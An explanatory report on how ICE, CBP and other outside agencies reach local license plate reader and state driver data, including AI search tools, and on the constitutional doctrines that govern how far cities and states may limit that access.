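# What Cities and States Can and Cannot Do to Limit AI Surveillance by Federal and Other Outside Agencies

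## How local cameras and records reach federal and out-of-state agencies

Cities, counties and states own or pay for many of the cameras that record traffic on American roads, and states keep the files that link license plates to names and addresses. Federal agencies and police departments in other states search the data from both. The dispute over this access centers on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people from inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol. Both are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Some of the cameras they have access to belong to sanctuary jurisdictions, meaning states, counties and cities whose laws limit their own role in federal immigration enforcement.

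A city or state's ability to limit these searches depends heavily on who controls the camera, record or account. A city council can change the rules for its own police department, but it cannot change the settings of an app on a federal agent's phone.

### From the camera to the search

Most of the argument concerns automated license plate readers, cameras that use software to read passing plates and store the time and place of each in searchable records. The leading vendor is Flock Safety, founded in 2017. A Pew Research Center analysis put the number of Flock cameras at more than 100,000 in November (Seets, *What We Know*, 2026), while the company told Axios it had over 120,000 (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). Volunteers who map plate readers of every make had found 133,607 by August 20, about 82% of them Flock's, and their map is probably incomplete (SlashGear,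 *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, 2026). Flock connects to more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies and says its cameras make over 20 billion plate reads a month (Stateline, *Worried about surveillance, states enact privacy laws and restrict license plate readers*).

Plate readers photograph every passing car, whether or not the driver has done anything wrong. One of these cameras takes roughly six to 12 still images of each car, according to a ZDNET guide that beSpacific excerpted. The Institute for Justice's *The Plate Privacy Project* explains that plate readers of this type upload their images within seconds, with the precise location attached, and that software on the vendor's server reads them. The software extracts the plate number, make, model, color, direction of travel, body damage and bumper stickers, all of which become text in Flock's central database.

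Software also immediately compares the plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles. Many departments use lists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which has separate lists for categories such as stolen vehicles and missing persons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in June 2026 that only ICE adds entries to one of these lists, "Immigration Violator", and that each local agency turns the list on or off in a menu. If the list is on and the car matches, the local department gets an alert. According to Flock, ICE does not get one, though the department may call ICE.

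If nothing matches, officers can still search the record later by entering a plate or a description, a time frame and a reason for the search. Flock logs these searches. Camera owners can see a version of the log, called the network audit, that lists which outside users searched their cameras, when, and for what stated reason, but not what they found.

Until recently, Flock kept records for 30 days by default. In August, Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* that the company was cutting this to seven days, with longer storage for evidence in a numbered case. With enough cameras, a week of records can still show where a driver works and sleeps. The limit also covers only Flock's own copy, so an agency that has run a search decides how long to keep the results.

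### What the AI adds

A clerk could in principle read license plates from camera images, but software widens the range of searches an officer can run. Without a plate number, an officer can search for a pickup of a certain color with a roof rack and a broken window. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), also describes functions that flag repeat visitors to an area, find vehicles that often appear near one another, and list every vehicle that has visited a set of places. Officers can use these searches to find a suspect from a place or a pattern, whereas an ordinary plate check starts with a suspect they already have.

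Federal agencies run their own pattern analysis. The January 2026 DHS inventory of AI uses includes an ICE tool for license plate data, which the department says helps investigators find "potentially relevant vehicle movements and patterns" (quoted in MeriTalk). The Daily Beast's *Trump Hatches Creepy New Plot to Target Suspicious Drivers* reports, citing an Associated Press investigation, that CBP algorithms flag drivers as suspicious based on their travel patterns and that the agency passes tips to local police, who make the stop.

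Face recognition software compares a face image with stored images to suggest who the person is. Flock's chief executive says the company's license plate cameras don't do this, and The Week's *Tools of surveillance* repeats the point. ICE gets face recognition from other sources, including Clearview, a private face-search company. Reason reported that ICE has signed contracts with Clearview worth at least $3.6 million.

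ICE also uses software that joins databases different agencies built for different purposes. The main example is ELITE, from the data company Palantir. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), which counted more than 200 active AI uses across DHS, up nearly 37% in about half a year, reports that ELITE uses generative AI to extract information from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* cites a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media, which shows that ELITE draws on health department data among other sources and maps potential deportation targets, each with a confidence score for the address. DHS decided that ELITE was not a "high-impact" use, a designation that would have brought stricter risk controls, because its output is limited to addresses, even though an address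 is what an arrest team needs.

Local records that reveal little on their own become more valuable when they are linked. A plate reader records a vehicle's location without the driver's name. An agency that can also search state driver files, which contain names and addresses but no movements, can find out who drives the car and where it has been.

### Seven routes to the data

An outside agency can get at this material in at least seven ways, and a different body controls each.

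| Route | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| An account or sharing link that the city grants | The city |
| A vendor's setting or contract term | The vendor, within the contract that the city signed |
| A local officer who searches on the agency's behalf | The officer's own department and state; the camera owner controls only whether that department can search |
| State records such as driver files | The state |
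| Legal process | The agency that issues the demand and the court that enforces it |
| Purchase from a private holder | The seller and the federal buyer |
| The agency's own cameras and phones | The federal agency |

The simplest route is for a city to grant access itself. According to *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), by Flock Safety's chief executive, a department can share with one other agency, every agency within a radius, its whole state, or nobody. It can also join National Lookup, which lets members across the country search one another's cameras for a full plate number. Flock told Congress in August 2025 that 75% of its customers had joined, according to The Independent. Flock's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE or Federal Agencies?* names national parks, veterans' hospitals and military bases as federal customers, and any of them can ask a city for a one-to-one link. UWCHR calls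 such a direct link the "front door" and found that at least eight Washington agencies had set one up with the Border Patrol during 2025.

The role of vendor settings is less clear. In the summer of 2025, the Border Patrol was searching the cameras of Washington State police departments that had not knowingly given it access. The deputy police chief of Renton, a Seattle suburb, denied that his department had ever ticked a box to give federal agencies access (NHPR, 2025). Flock attributed CBP's access to a pilot program that it had not previously disclosed. UWCHR calls this access the "back door", but could not establish whether Flock had enabled it or whether some departments had joined National Lookup without realizing who else was a member. Flock then put federal users in a separate category and removed them from statewide and nationwide searches (Flock Safety, *Ensuring Local Compliance*,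 2025).

Flock Safety has since said, in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), that customers own their data, that it shares nothing without their permission unless the law requires it, and that it has no contract with ICE or any other part of DHS. But in October 2025 the ACLU (2025) reported that Flock's default agreement let the company share data with federal and local agencies for "investigative purposes" even where a department had allowed only its own officers to access the data. Both accounts can be true, since Flock may hold a right that it chooses not to use, but a city that relies only on its sharing settings depends on Flock continuing to make that choice.

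In the "side door" route, an ICE agent asks a police officer who has an account to run a search, so ICE needs no account of its own. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* first documented the practice in May 2025, using logs in which officers had typed "immigration" and similar words as the reason for their searches. The officer may work far from the camera. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that thousands of agencies around the country were sharing data with the police of Florida's fish and wildlife commission, who regularly ran searches for ICE. Wilkins (2026), *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*, reports that the practice was still growing in late 2026. A city's ban on helping ICE binds only its own officers, so a Florida officer with access to the city's cameras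 can still search them for ICE. Flock's August 2026 changes are most relevant to this route because they require a case code for each search and let camera owners choose which types of offense outsiders may search for.

States control access to their own records, at least initially. In July 2025, a television reporter discovered that ICE and other federal agencies had searched the Washington licensing department's driver and plate database thousands of times. The department then said it had suspended access for fourteen federal agencies. Stateline lists Washington, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York as states that have specifically blocked ICE from driver's license records.

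Legal process is a formal demand, such as a subpoena or a warrant. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena for records without a judge, but if the recipient refuses, the agency must ask a court to enforce it. The agency can subpoena the vendor as easily as the city, because the vendor stores the records. A judicial warrant is signed by a judge and allows a search whether or not the holder of the records agrees. ICE officials also sign their own administrative warrants, which authorize the arrest of a person but do not require a city to hand over data.

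Federal agencies can also buy plate data from companies without going through the city. Reason's *How ICE Is Watching Your Thanksgiving Drive* (2025) reports that ICE agents use a phone app called Mobile Companion, which runs on plate data from Motorola, owner of two plate-reader services, and that the Drug Enforcement Administration buys plate data as well. Flock told *The Atlantic* in November 2026 that it was the only major plate-reader company without a DHS contract. Police also get data from private businesses. UWCHR names Home Depot, Lowe's and the country's largest mall owner among those that share their Flock data with law enforcement.

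Finally, federal agencies have their own devices, which would keep working even if a city removed all of its cameras. The Border Patrol runs a network of hidden license plate readers, and federal agents carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face or fingerprint with government records.

### Federal law, state law and cities

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state and local law. An act of Congress is valid only if the Constitution gives Congress the power to pass it. White House press releases and requests from ICE field offices are not laws, so the clause does not apply to them.

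Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces a state or local one. Sometimes Congress explicitly displaces state law, which is called express preemption. For example, federal immigration law expressly preempts most state penalties on employers who hire unauthorized workers. Where Congress is silent, a court may still find field preemption if federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state laws, even those that agree with it. The Supreme Court relied on field preemption in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) to strike down a state law that made it a crime to be without federal alien registration papers.

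A court can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. The conflict is clear when nobody could obey both laws. Obstacle preemption, where a state law interferes with what Congress meant a federal law to achieve, is more contested. Arizona, for example, made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to seek work, and the Supreme Court held that this interfered with Congress's deliberate choice to punish employers and spare workers from prosecution. Judges can apply obstacle preemption broadly or narrowly because they must first decide what Congress intended, and federal lawyers have used it to challenge sanctuary laws.

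A sanctuary law withholds state help, whereas Arizona was adding its own enforcement, so the anti-commandeering rule is relevant. Under that rule, the federal government may not order states or their officers to enact or carry out a federal program. A state that tries to regulate federal agents faces a separate limit, intergovernmental immunity, which bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors.

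Cities are in a weaker legal position than states. The Constitution doesn't mention them, and federal constitutional law treats a city as a subdivision of its state. The state can create a city, redraw its boundaries, take away its powers or abolish it, as the Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907). Many state constitutions grant cities some self-government, known as "home rule", but the amount varies. A city can usually invoke its state's constitutional protection against the federal government, but it has much less protection against the state itself. For example, Washington state's Keep Washington Working law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement, while another state's legislature can require its local police to assist with it.

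### What a court ruling decides

Many of the rulings on these questions come before trial, and it is easy to read too much into them. The complaint that opens a lawsuit contains allegations. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026 over federal agents' face scanning on the street. Their 103-page complaint gives one side's account, which is described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

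The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then give the plaintiff any remedy. A judge can also dismiss a case because the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning it has no injury of its own that the court could repair, and such a ruling leaves the main question undecided. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues and neither side has won. In February 2025, for example, a federal court in Virginia let residents proceed with a lawsuit over the city of Norfolk's use of Flock cameras. Gibbons-Shapiro (2026), in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, writes that the court "has challenged" the city's use of the cameras, but the ruling did not decide whether that use was legal.

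A preliminary injunction is a court order that makes a party do something, or stop doing it, while the case continues. The side requesting it must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor the order. The judge has to predict the outcome, often from limited evidence, and may rule differently after trial.

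A judge who dismisses a federal suit against a sanctuary law on the merits has decided that the government would lose even if its version of the facts were true. Denying a preliminary injunction means only that the government hasn't shown enough yet. Either side can usually appeal. A district judge's opinion doesn't bind other judges, a federal appeals court's published opinion binds the federal trial courts in its group of states, and only the Supreme Court settles a question of federal law for the whole country.

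## The case that cities and states may withhold their help

Sanctuary jurisdictions defend their refusal to help enforce immigration law by arguing that no federal law orders a city or state to help, and that such a law would be unconstitutional if Congress passed one.

In *The Renewed Assault on Sanctuary Cities*, the law professors Su, Cuison-Villazor and Gulasekaram (2025) set out the first step of the argument by asking what federal law forbids, allows and requires local officials to do. They find many things that it forbids or allows, but no federal law that requires local officials to help enforce immigration law. States must not create their own registration rules for immigrants, for example. They may sign a 287(g) agreement, under which local officers perform federal immigration functions. They may also honor a detainer, which is a federal request that a jail hold a person, or give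 notice before release, so that immigration officers can take custody. The professors think only one statute, Section 1373, even relates to sanctuary policies. It forbids limits on exchanging information about a person's citizenship or immigration status with federal immigration authorities, but it doesn't order anyone to send that information.

Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, concluded in a February 2025 advisory opinion that immigration detainers are requests, and that even if they were commands, federal officials could not make state officers imprison people. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota recounts this opinion in *United States of America v. State of Minnesota* (2026), the July ruling that dismissed a federal suit against the state, two of its cities and a county. One of the laws challenged in that suit, a Minneapolis ordinance that binds only the city's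 own employees, bars public safety officials from taking any law enforcement action to enforce federal immigration laws.

Civil-liberties groups also give practical reasons for withholding help. In the appeal over Illinois's sanctuary laws, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois* (2026), which three other groups joined, argues that residents who fear immigration consequences are reluctant to work with the police, and that sanctuary policies save police resources for criminal cases. Whether or not these arguments persuade a city council, its right to refuse comes from three Supreme Court decisions, about radioactive waste, handgun sales and sports betting.

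### Radioactive waste

From 1979, only three sites in the country, in Nevada, Washington and South Carolina, took low-level radioactive waste, and the governors of all three wanted to take less of it or none. Congress responded with a law, amended in 1985, that made each state responsible for the waste generated within its borders. States got money for meeting a series of deadlines, but if they missed them they faced higher charges at the existing sites and could eventually lose access. Under the harshest sanction, a state that still couldn't dispose of its waste by 1996 would have to take ownership of it whenever the producer asked, and would be liable for damages if it was slow to do so.

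New York and two of its counties sued. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the payments and the access rules but struck down the ownership provision, six to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the provision offered states a choice between two things that Congress had no power to order. Forcing a state to own the waste would press it into serving a federal program, and telling it to regulate waste to federal specifications would be commanding it to legislate. The Court accepted that Congress could regulate the waste itself and displace state rules about it, but Congress could not make the states do the regulating.

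O'Connor based this on the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation, Congress mostly had to act through the states, which worked badly. The delegates rejected a plan that would have kept the states as intermediaries and chose one that let Congress make laws for individuals directly. An early draft of the rejected plan would have had state executive officers carry out federal laws.

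In dissent, Justice Byron White argued that if New York refused to deal with its waste, another state would have to carry the burden, according to Ballotpedia's *New York v. United States (1992)*. This objection applies less to sanctuary laws, because when a city refuses to search its cameras for ICE, the work falls mainly to ICE, which has its own staff and budget.

### Handgun checks

The next case, *Printz v. United States*, is the closest to plate-reader searches. The Brady Act required background checks on handgun buyers and temporarily gave the job to local chief law enforcement officers. They had five business days to make a reasonable effort to find out whether a purchase would be illegal. Punch and Jurists' *Printz v. U.S.* quotes the requirement to do "research in whatever state and local record keeping systems" were available. Congress had therefore ordered local officers to search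 local databases for a federal purpose.

Two sheriffs sued, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court struck the order down. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), an official commentary, explains that the Court had already ruled that Congress could not command a state's legislature, and in *Printz* it extended that ruling to stop Congress from getting around the limit by conscripting the state's officers.

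Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Printz* also protects the officers of a state's "political subdivisions", including city police. The rule covers routine tasks as well as policy decisions, and judges don't weigh the burden on local officers against the federal government's need for help. Such a balancing test would probably favor ICE in surveillance cases, because a license plate search takes an officer very little time.

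States can still volunteer their help, as O'Connor noted in her concurrence, summarized in Ballotpedia's *Printz v. United States*. The Court did not decide whether Congress may require states merely to provide information, and federal lawyers have since relied on that gap.

### Sports betting, and why a ban counts as an order

A 1992 federal law, the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" sports betting, though it didn't make betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey legalized sports betting in 2012, and the sports leagues sued and won. During that case the federal government told the Supreme Court that New Jersey was free to repeal its old prohibitions in whole or in part. So in 2014 New Jersey repealed them for adults at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The leagues sued again, and the federal government now argued that this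 partial repeal was an illegal authorization.

In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the leagues' attempt to distinguish the betting law from the laws in the earlier cases. The leagues argued that those laws had required states to act, whereas the betting law only prohibited them from acting. Justice Samuel Alito called this distinction "empty" and wrote that it was chance that the earlier laws had required action. He gave the example of Congress ordering states with legal sports betting to ban it and all other states to keep their bans. The first states would have to pass a law and the others would be unable to repeal one, but Alito saw no good reason to think the order to act intruded more on a state's authority.

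Without this holding, Congress could get around the anti-commandeering rule by rewording a command as a ban. Instead of "Every city shall give ICE access to its cameras," it could write "No city may restrict ICE's access to its cameras," which would have the same effect. After *Murphy*, the second version is also invalid. Section 1373 is written as a ban too, which is why its validity is in dispute.

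### When a federal law displaces a state one

The federal government also defended the betting law as ordinary preemption. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a federal provision must meet two requirements to displace state law.

A federal law can override state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause doesn't grant such a power, so citing federal supremacy isn't enough.

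The provision must also be best read as regulating private actors, and Congress's wording isn't decisive. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 reads like an order to states, forbidding them to make rules about air carriers' rates, routes and services, but its effect is to give airlines a right to do business free of such rules. Alito explained *Arizona v. United States* the same way, saying that federal registration law gives immigrants a right to be free of any other registration requirement. The challenged part of the betting law neither gave private actors a right to take bets nor forbade them to do so, so it could only be an order to the states.

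Sanctuary jurisdictions apply the same test to their own laws. If a city refuses to share its license plate data with ICE, federal lawyers need to identify a federal provision that regulates private people and conflicts with the refusal. A statute that only tells cities to cooperate would not be enough.

The rule doesn't apply, however, when Congress regulates an activity for states and private actors alike. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld a federal privacy law that restricts the release of driver's license information, because it covered private resellers as well as states and, as the Constitution Annotated quotes, regulated states "as the owners of databases". Cities and private companies both own databases of plate reads, so a federal law covering everyone who holds plate data would be much harder for a city to resist than one aimed at cities. But the law in *Condon* restricted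 disclosure, and the case didn't settle whether Congress could use the same approach to compel it.

### Three reasons for the rule

Alito gave three justifications for the anti-commandeering rule, all drawn from the earlier opinions.

One reason to let cities and states withhold their help is to protect liberty. The Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states so that each can check the other and individuals are better protected. For example, a federal agency that has to ask hundreds of city councils for access to their cameras will be able to track fewer people than one that can order them all to connect.

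Another is accountability, since voters need to know which government to blame. Suppose Congress could order a city to open its cameras to ICE. Residents would see arrests that began with city cameras and complain to council members who had no power to end the access. Voluntary cooperation can confuse voters too, which weakens this argument. In Renton, even the police department hadn't knowingly given the Border Patrol access. But Renton's voters could at least demand that city officials shut it off.

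The last reason is cost. Congress has much less reason to ask whether a program is worth the money when it can use state employees for free than when it has to pay for the program itself. This is a strong argument against making a city maintain cameras or pay an analyst's salary for ICE's benefit. It is weaker for a single search, which costs almost nothing, but *Printz* still protects an officer from being compelled to run one.

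### Searches, analysts, cameras and logins

The rule protects a city more clearly for some surveillance tasks than for others.

Running a search is the clearest case. A federal order that local police look up a license plate for ICE would closely resemble the Brady Act's order that they look up a gun buyer. Modern software makes the search faster and more revealing, but a local officer would still be running it on federal orders.

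Cities and states may just as clearly refuse to lend an analyst. If Congress required a police department to assign someone to review camera footage for a federal team, it would be conscripting a local officer. This would be true even if the assignment were temporary, since the duties in *Printz* were temporary too.

A city can also switch its cameras off or take them down. An order to keep them running would make the city spend its own money on a federal program. In *New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the waste law with a federal mining law it had upheld in 1981. A state could decline to run the mining program, and the federal government then had to do all the regulating itself. Federal agencies can likewise install their own cameras, as the Border Patrol already does. Congress couldn't forbid cities to remove cameras either, because *Murphy* treats such a ban the same way as an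 order to keep them running.

Granting a login is the least certain of the four. Once ICE has an account, its own agents do the searching and the city's staff have almost nothing to do. Federal lawyers can therefore describe a login as access to information, a question *Printz* left open. The city can reply that its staff must still approve the account, that it pays for the system, and that an order to open the system would apply only to governments. This argument is good, but it relies more on *Murphy* than on *Printz*, and *Condon* shows how Congress might try to get around it.

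All of this depends on a Supreme Court that has overturned several of its precedents in recent years. Su and colleagues, who defend sanctuary laws, think there is a strong chance that this round of litigation will end differently from the one in Trump's first term, which sanctuary jurisdictions mostly won. SCOCAblog's *Applying the Youngstown three scenario model to federalism conflicts* calls Tenth Amendment defenses arguably a state's strongest shield, but adds that they were largely ineffective until recently and that violations are hard to establish. Still, overturning *Printz* would be a large step, and many conservatives would object.

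### The same rule for guns

Conservatives would object to weakening the anti-commandeering rule because it protects them too. The sheriffs in *Printz* resisted a gun-control law, and the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for limits on federal power, calls the case the "lynchpin" of the doctrine. Many rural counties have since declared themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries", where local officers won't help enforce some or all federal gun laws. Their legal position is the same as Chicago's on immigration. If Congress could order Chicago's police to search license plates for ICE, a later Congress could order a county sheriff to search them for federal firearms agents.

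A Missouri gun law shows where this protection ends. The law, passed in 2021, declared certain federal gun laws invalid within the state and exposed police departments to lawsuits if their officers enforced them. A federal appeals court ruled against Missouri in 2024, accepting that the state could withhold its own officers' help but holding that it could not do so by declaring federal law invalid. A city's camera policy is therefore safer if it only sets rules for the city's own staff and does not claim that ICE is acting illegally.

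## The case that federal law overrides local limits

The Justice Department accepts that it can't order states to enforce immigration law. The United States' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a brief about New York's driver records, says the federal government "has not suggested that it could compel New York's active participation" and only wants New York to stop interfering. The two sides therefore disagree about when a refusal to help becomes interference.

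The brief challenges New York's Green Light Law of 2019, which lets people get an ordinary driver's license without proving they are in the country lawfully. With a few exceptions, the law also bars the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from giving records to ICE or CBP without a court order or judicial warrant. If either agency asks for someone's records, the DMV must tell that person within three days. Anyone else who receives DMV records, including a federal agency, must certify that it won't use them for civil immigration purposes or pass them to immigration agencies. It must also log how it used the records and which immigration agencies received them, and keep that log for five years. Violating the certification or logging rules is a felony.

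The department has made similar claims against Illinois, Colorado, Minnesota and many others. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sanctuary" Jurisdictions* sorts traditional sanctuary policies into "don't enforce", "don't ask" and "don't tell" rules. The department challenges all three, but its arguments are strongest against "don't tell" rules. These rules restrict information sharing, so they matter most for cameras and databases.

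### Handing over information

In *Printz*, the federal government defended the Brady Act by pointing to other laws that already required states to report to federal agencies. Scalia answered that some of those laws required only "the provision of information to the Federal Government", whereas the Brady Act forced local officers to help run a program. O'Connor's concurrence mentioned one of these laws, which requires police departments to report missing children. Those reports go to the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that supplies plate readers with hotlists.

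The missing-children law is a good example for the department because few people would want a court to strike it down. Federal lawyers can argue that if Congress can make police report a missing child, it can also make them report where a camera last recorded a particular car. The New York brief goes further and cites *Printz* as if the Court had already held that requiring police to supply information isn't commandeering, but the Court left that question for a later case.

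The department also cites *Reno v. Condon*, South Carolina's challenge to the Driver's Privacy Protection Act. Congress passed the act in 1994, when many states were selling motorists' names and addresses. South Carolina argued that its employees would have to learn and apply the act's complicated rules. The Court agreed that this would take time and effort but unanimously found no commandeering, because the act didn't make the state regulate its own citizens or help enforce federal law against private people.

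Besides restricting disclosure, the act requires states to release driver data for a few purposes, such as vehicle recalls. This helps the department's case, since the Court upheld a law that included a duty to disclose. However, the Court didn't analyze that duty separately, and the act allows states to give data to law enforcement agencies but doesn't require it.

*Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) gives the department more recent support. The case concerned the Indian Child Welfare Act, which governs the adoption and foster care of Native American children. The act requires states to keep a record of each placement and produce it when the Interior Department or the child's tribe asks. State courts must also send their adoption decrees to the Interior Department. The Supreme Court upheld these duties, holding that Congress may impose record-keeping requirements connected with state-court proceedings.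 Its historical evidence included early naturalization laws that required state courts to record citizenship applications.

In *Brackeen*, the Court approved a federal demand for state records, relying partly on examples from immigration law. But state courts are a special case, because the Supremacy Clause expressly binds state judges to apply federal law. A police department belongs to the executive branch, like the sheriffs in *Printz*, and the Court didn't decide in *Brackeen* what Congress may demand from police files.

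Section 1373 is milder than a reporting duty because it only bars states from stopping employees who want to answer ICE. The federal appeals court that covers New York upheld it for this reason in 1999, writing that states have no "untrammeled right to forbid all voluntary cooperation" by their officials. That ruling came 19 years before *Murphy* set out the private-actor test. The department says Section 1373 meets the test because the information helps enforce federal law against immigrants, who are private actors.

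This argument proves too much. The Brady Act's background checks helped enforce federal law against private gun buyers, and the Court still struck down the order to run them. Even the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors less immigration, treats the validity of Section 1373 and the nearly identical Section 1644 as the "fundamental question" in these disputes, in *Is Federal Anti-Sanctuary Law Constitutional?*

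### A scheme that depends on cooperation

The department also relies on obstacle preemption, which doesn't require a valid federal ban on sanctuary laws. It argues that Congress designed immigration enforcement around cooperation and that states may not obstruct that system.

Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, the main federal immigration statute, the government generally may not deport someone serving a prison sentence until the sentence ends, so states can punish offenders first. For many crimes, the act then requires federal officers to take the person into custody on release, which is hard if the jail won't give them a release date. The act also requires federal officials to answer when a state or city asks about someone's immigration status. On this view, a state that punishes offenders first and uses federal information, but sends nothing back, accepts the benefits of the federal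 system without doing its part. In the Illinois appeal, federal lawyers wrote that the state, Chicago and Cook County had rejected the federal system "in favor of one defendants created", according to WTTW News' *Judges Weigh Trump Appeal After Lawsuit Seeking to Overturn, Illinois, Chicago Sanctuary* (2026).

New York's law is a stronger example for the department because it does more than withhold help. When the DMV warns someone that ICE has asked about them, that person can disappear before ICE arrives. The department compares the warning to tipping off the target of a search warrant and says it amounts to the federal crime of harboring. The certification rule also stops police in other states and federal agents who don't work on immigration from sharing DMV records with ICE, even if they want to.

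The department's case is harder to make because Congress never clearly required cooperation. At the Seventh Circuit's hearing in the Illinois appeal on October 29, 2026, Judge Rebecca Taibleson, a Trump appointee, said that current law "clearly stopped short of requiring" states to share information or hand people over. She doubted that judges should turn "this sort of ambiguity into a mandate".

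The department's best reply is that a state law can be an obstacle to federal law without breaking an explicit federal rule, as Arizona's ban on unauthorized immigrants seeking work was. But Arizona had added its own penalties. If Illinois obstructs federal law merely by declining to help, it effectively has a duty to help, and the anti-commandeering rule bars Congress from imposing that duty.

### Laws that single out immigration agencies

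A state law can also be invalid because of how it treats the federal government, even if it doesn't conflict with any act of Congress. This rule, called intergovernmental immunity, goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a bank that Congress had created. The Constitution doesn't mention this immunity, but judges inferred it from the Supremacy Clause. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *United States v. New York et al* (2026), which announces a brief by seven legal scholars in the New York appeal, calls it a "judge-made doctrine".

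One branch of the doctrine bars states from directly regulating the federal government or how its officials do their jobs, even through a law that applies to everyone. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court threw out Maryland's conviction of a mail-truck driver for driving without a state license. States have more freedom to regulate companies that deal with the federal government, even if this raises federal costs. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court let North Dakota require labels on liquor that out-of-state companies sold to military bases.

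New York's certification rule is vulnerable here because it threatens federal officials with a felony charge over how they use and share records. The department says the warrant rule also regulates federal officers, since they must go to a judge before getting the data. New York answers that the warrant rule governs only what its own DMV may release. New York has the better argument on the warrant rule, because under the department's reasoning, any condition on access to a state's files would count as regulating the federal agents who request them.

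The other branch bars states from discriminating against the federal government or its contractors by treating them worse than others in a similar position, unless Congress has clearly allowed it. *United States v. Washington* (2022) involved the Hanford site in Washington State, which once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The federal government now uses private contractors to clean it up. In 2018, the state made it easier for workers there to claim compensation for illness. If a worker developed one of a list of diseases, the state would presume that the job had caused it, and the employer had to show otherwise. The law covered people who worked for the United States, directly or through a contractor, but not those who worked for the state or for other private employers.

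The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Washington because the law explicitly singled out the federal government's workforce and imposed costs on the government that state and private employers didn't bear. Washington argued that Congress had consented, because a federal statute lets states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal land and projects. The Court held that this statute didn't clearly permit laws that discriminate against the federal government.

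The comparison with other employers was essential because a law can name a federal agency without discriminating if nobody in a similar position gets better treatment. In *Dawson v. Steager* (2019), West Virginia had exempted some retired state officers' pensions from income tax but taxed the pension of a retired federal marshal who had done similar work.

The department says New York treats ICE and CBP worse than every other user of DMV records. A Minnesota statute, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota quoted in its July ruling, makes a similar distinction. It lets the state share some driver data with federal agencies that don't enforce immigration law, but only if they don't pass it to agencies that mainly enforce immigration law. States reply that no one else is in ICE's position. The department supported this reply when it conceded in the Illinois case that only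 the federal government enforces civil immigration law, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois* records.

The department's claim is stronger where state police do comparable work. In May 2026, it sued Maine, Massachusetts, Oregon and Washington over undercover license plates, which hide that an unmarked car belongs to law enforcement. It alleges that Oregon paused these plates for federal agencies but not for state and local police, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center's tracker, *Federal Litigation Between the U.S. Government and Sanctuary Jurisdictions*. A local detective who follows suspects in an unmarked car is plausibly comparable to a federal agent who does the same.

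Cities face a similar risk when they set rules for their plate readers. If a city shares its cameras with police departments across the country but blocks every federal agency, the department can easily point out that the city treats federal agencies worse than other outside users. A city that bars all outside users from running civil immigration searches faces less risk, although the department would still say that the rule targets ICE.

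The department also argues that a city can't get around the immunity by working through private companies. It cites a 2024 appeals court ruling against King County, Washington, which had tried to stop companies that leased space at its airport from servicing ICE charter flights. The ruling matters for camera contracts because a city might want its vendor to refuse all federal business.

### Danger to officers and the public

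The United States' February 2025 complaint against Illinois describes sanctuary cities as "safe havens from federal law enforcement detection". At the Seventh Circuit hearing, the government's lawyer, Michael Talent, said that federal agents can't enter detention facilities across Illinois and that local officials can't share information about the people inside. He said agents therefore have to wait outside and arrest people on the street after their release, which he called "dangerous and difficult".

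The New York brief makes a similar point about traffic stops. Before the Green Light Law, an ICE or CBP officer could use DMV data to match a license plate to the car's registered owner, which could lead to information about arrest warrants or a safety alert. An ICE official said in a sworn statement that losing this access puts officers "at a tactical disadvantage".

Ohio and 22 other states (2025) filed a brief supporting the department in the Illinois case. They argue that sanctuary states "impose the costs of their undemocratic choice on the rest of the Nation" (quoted in Legal Newsline). They say these costs include crime and strain on schools, housing and emergency services.

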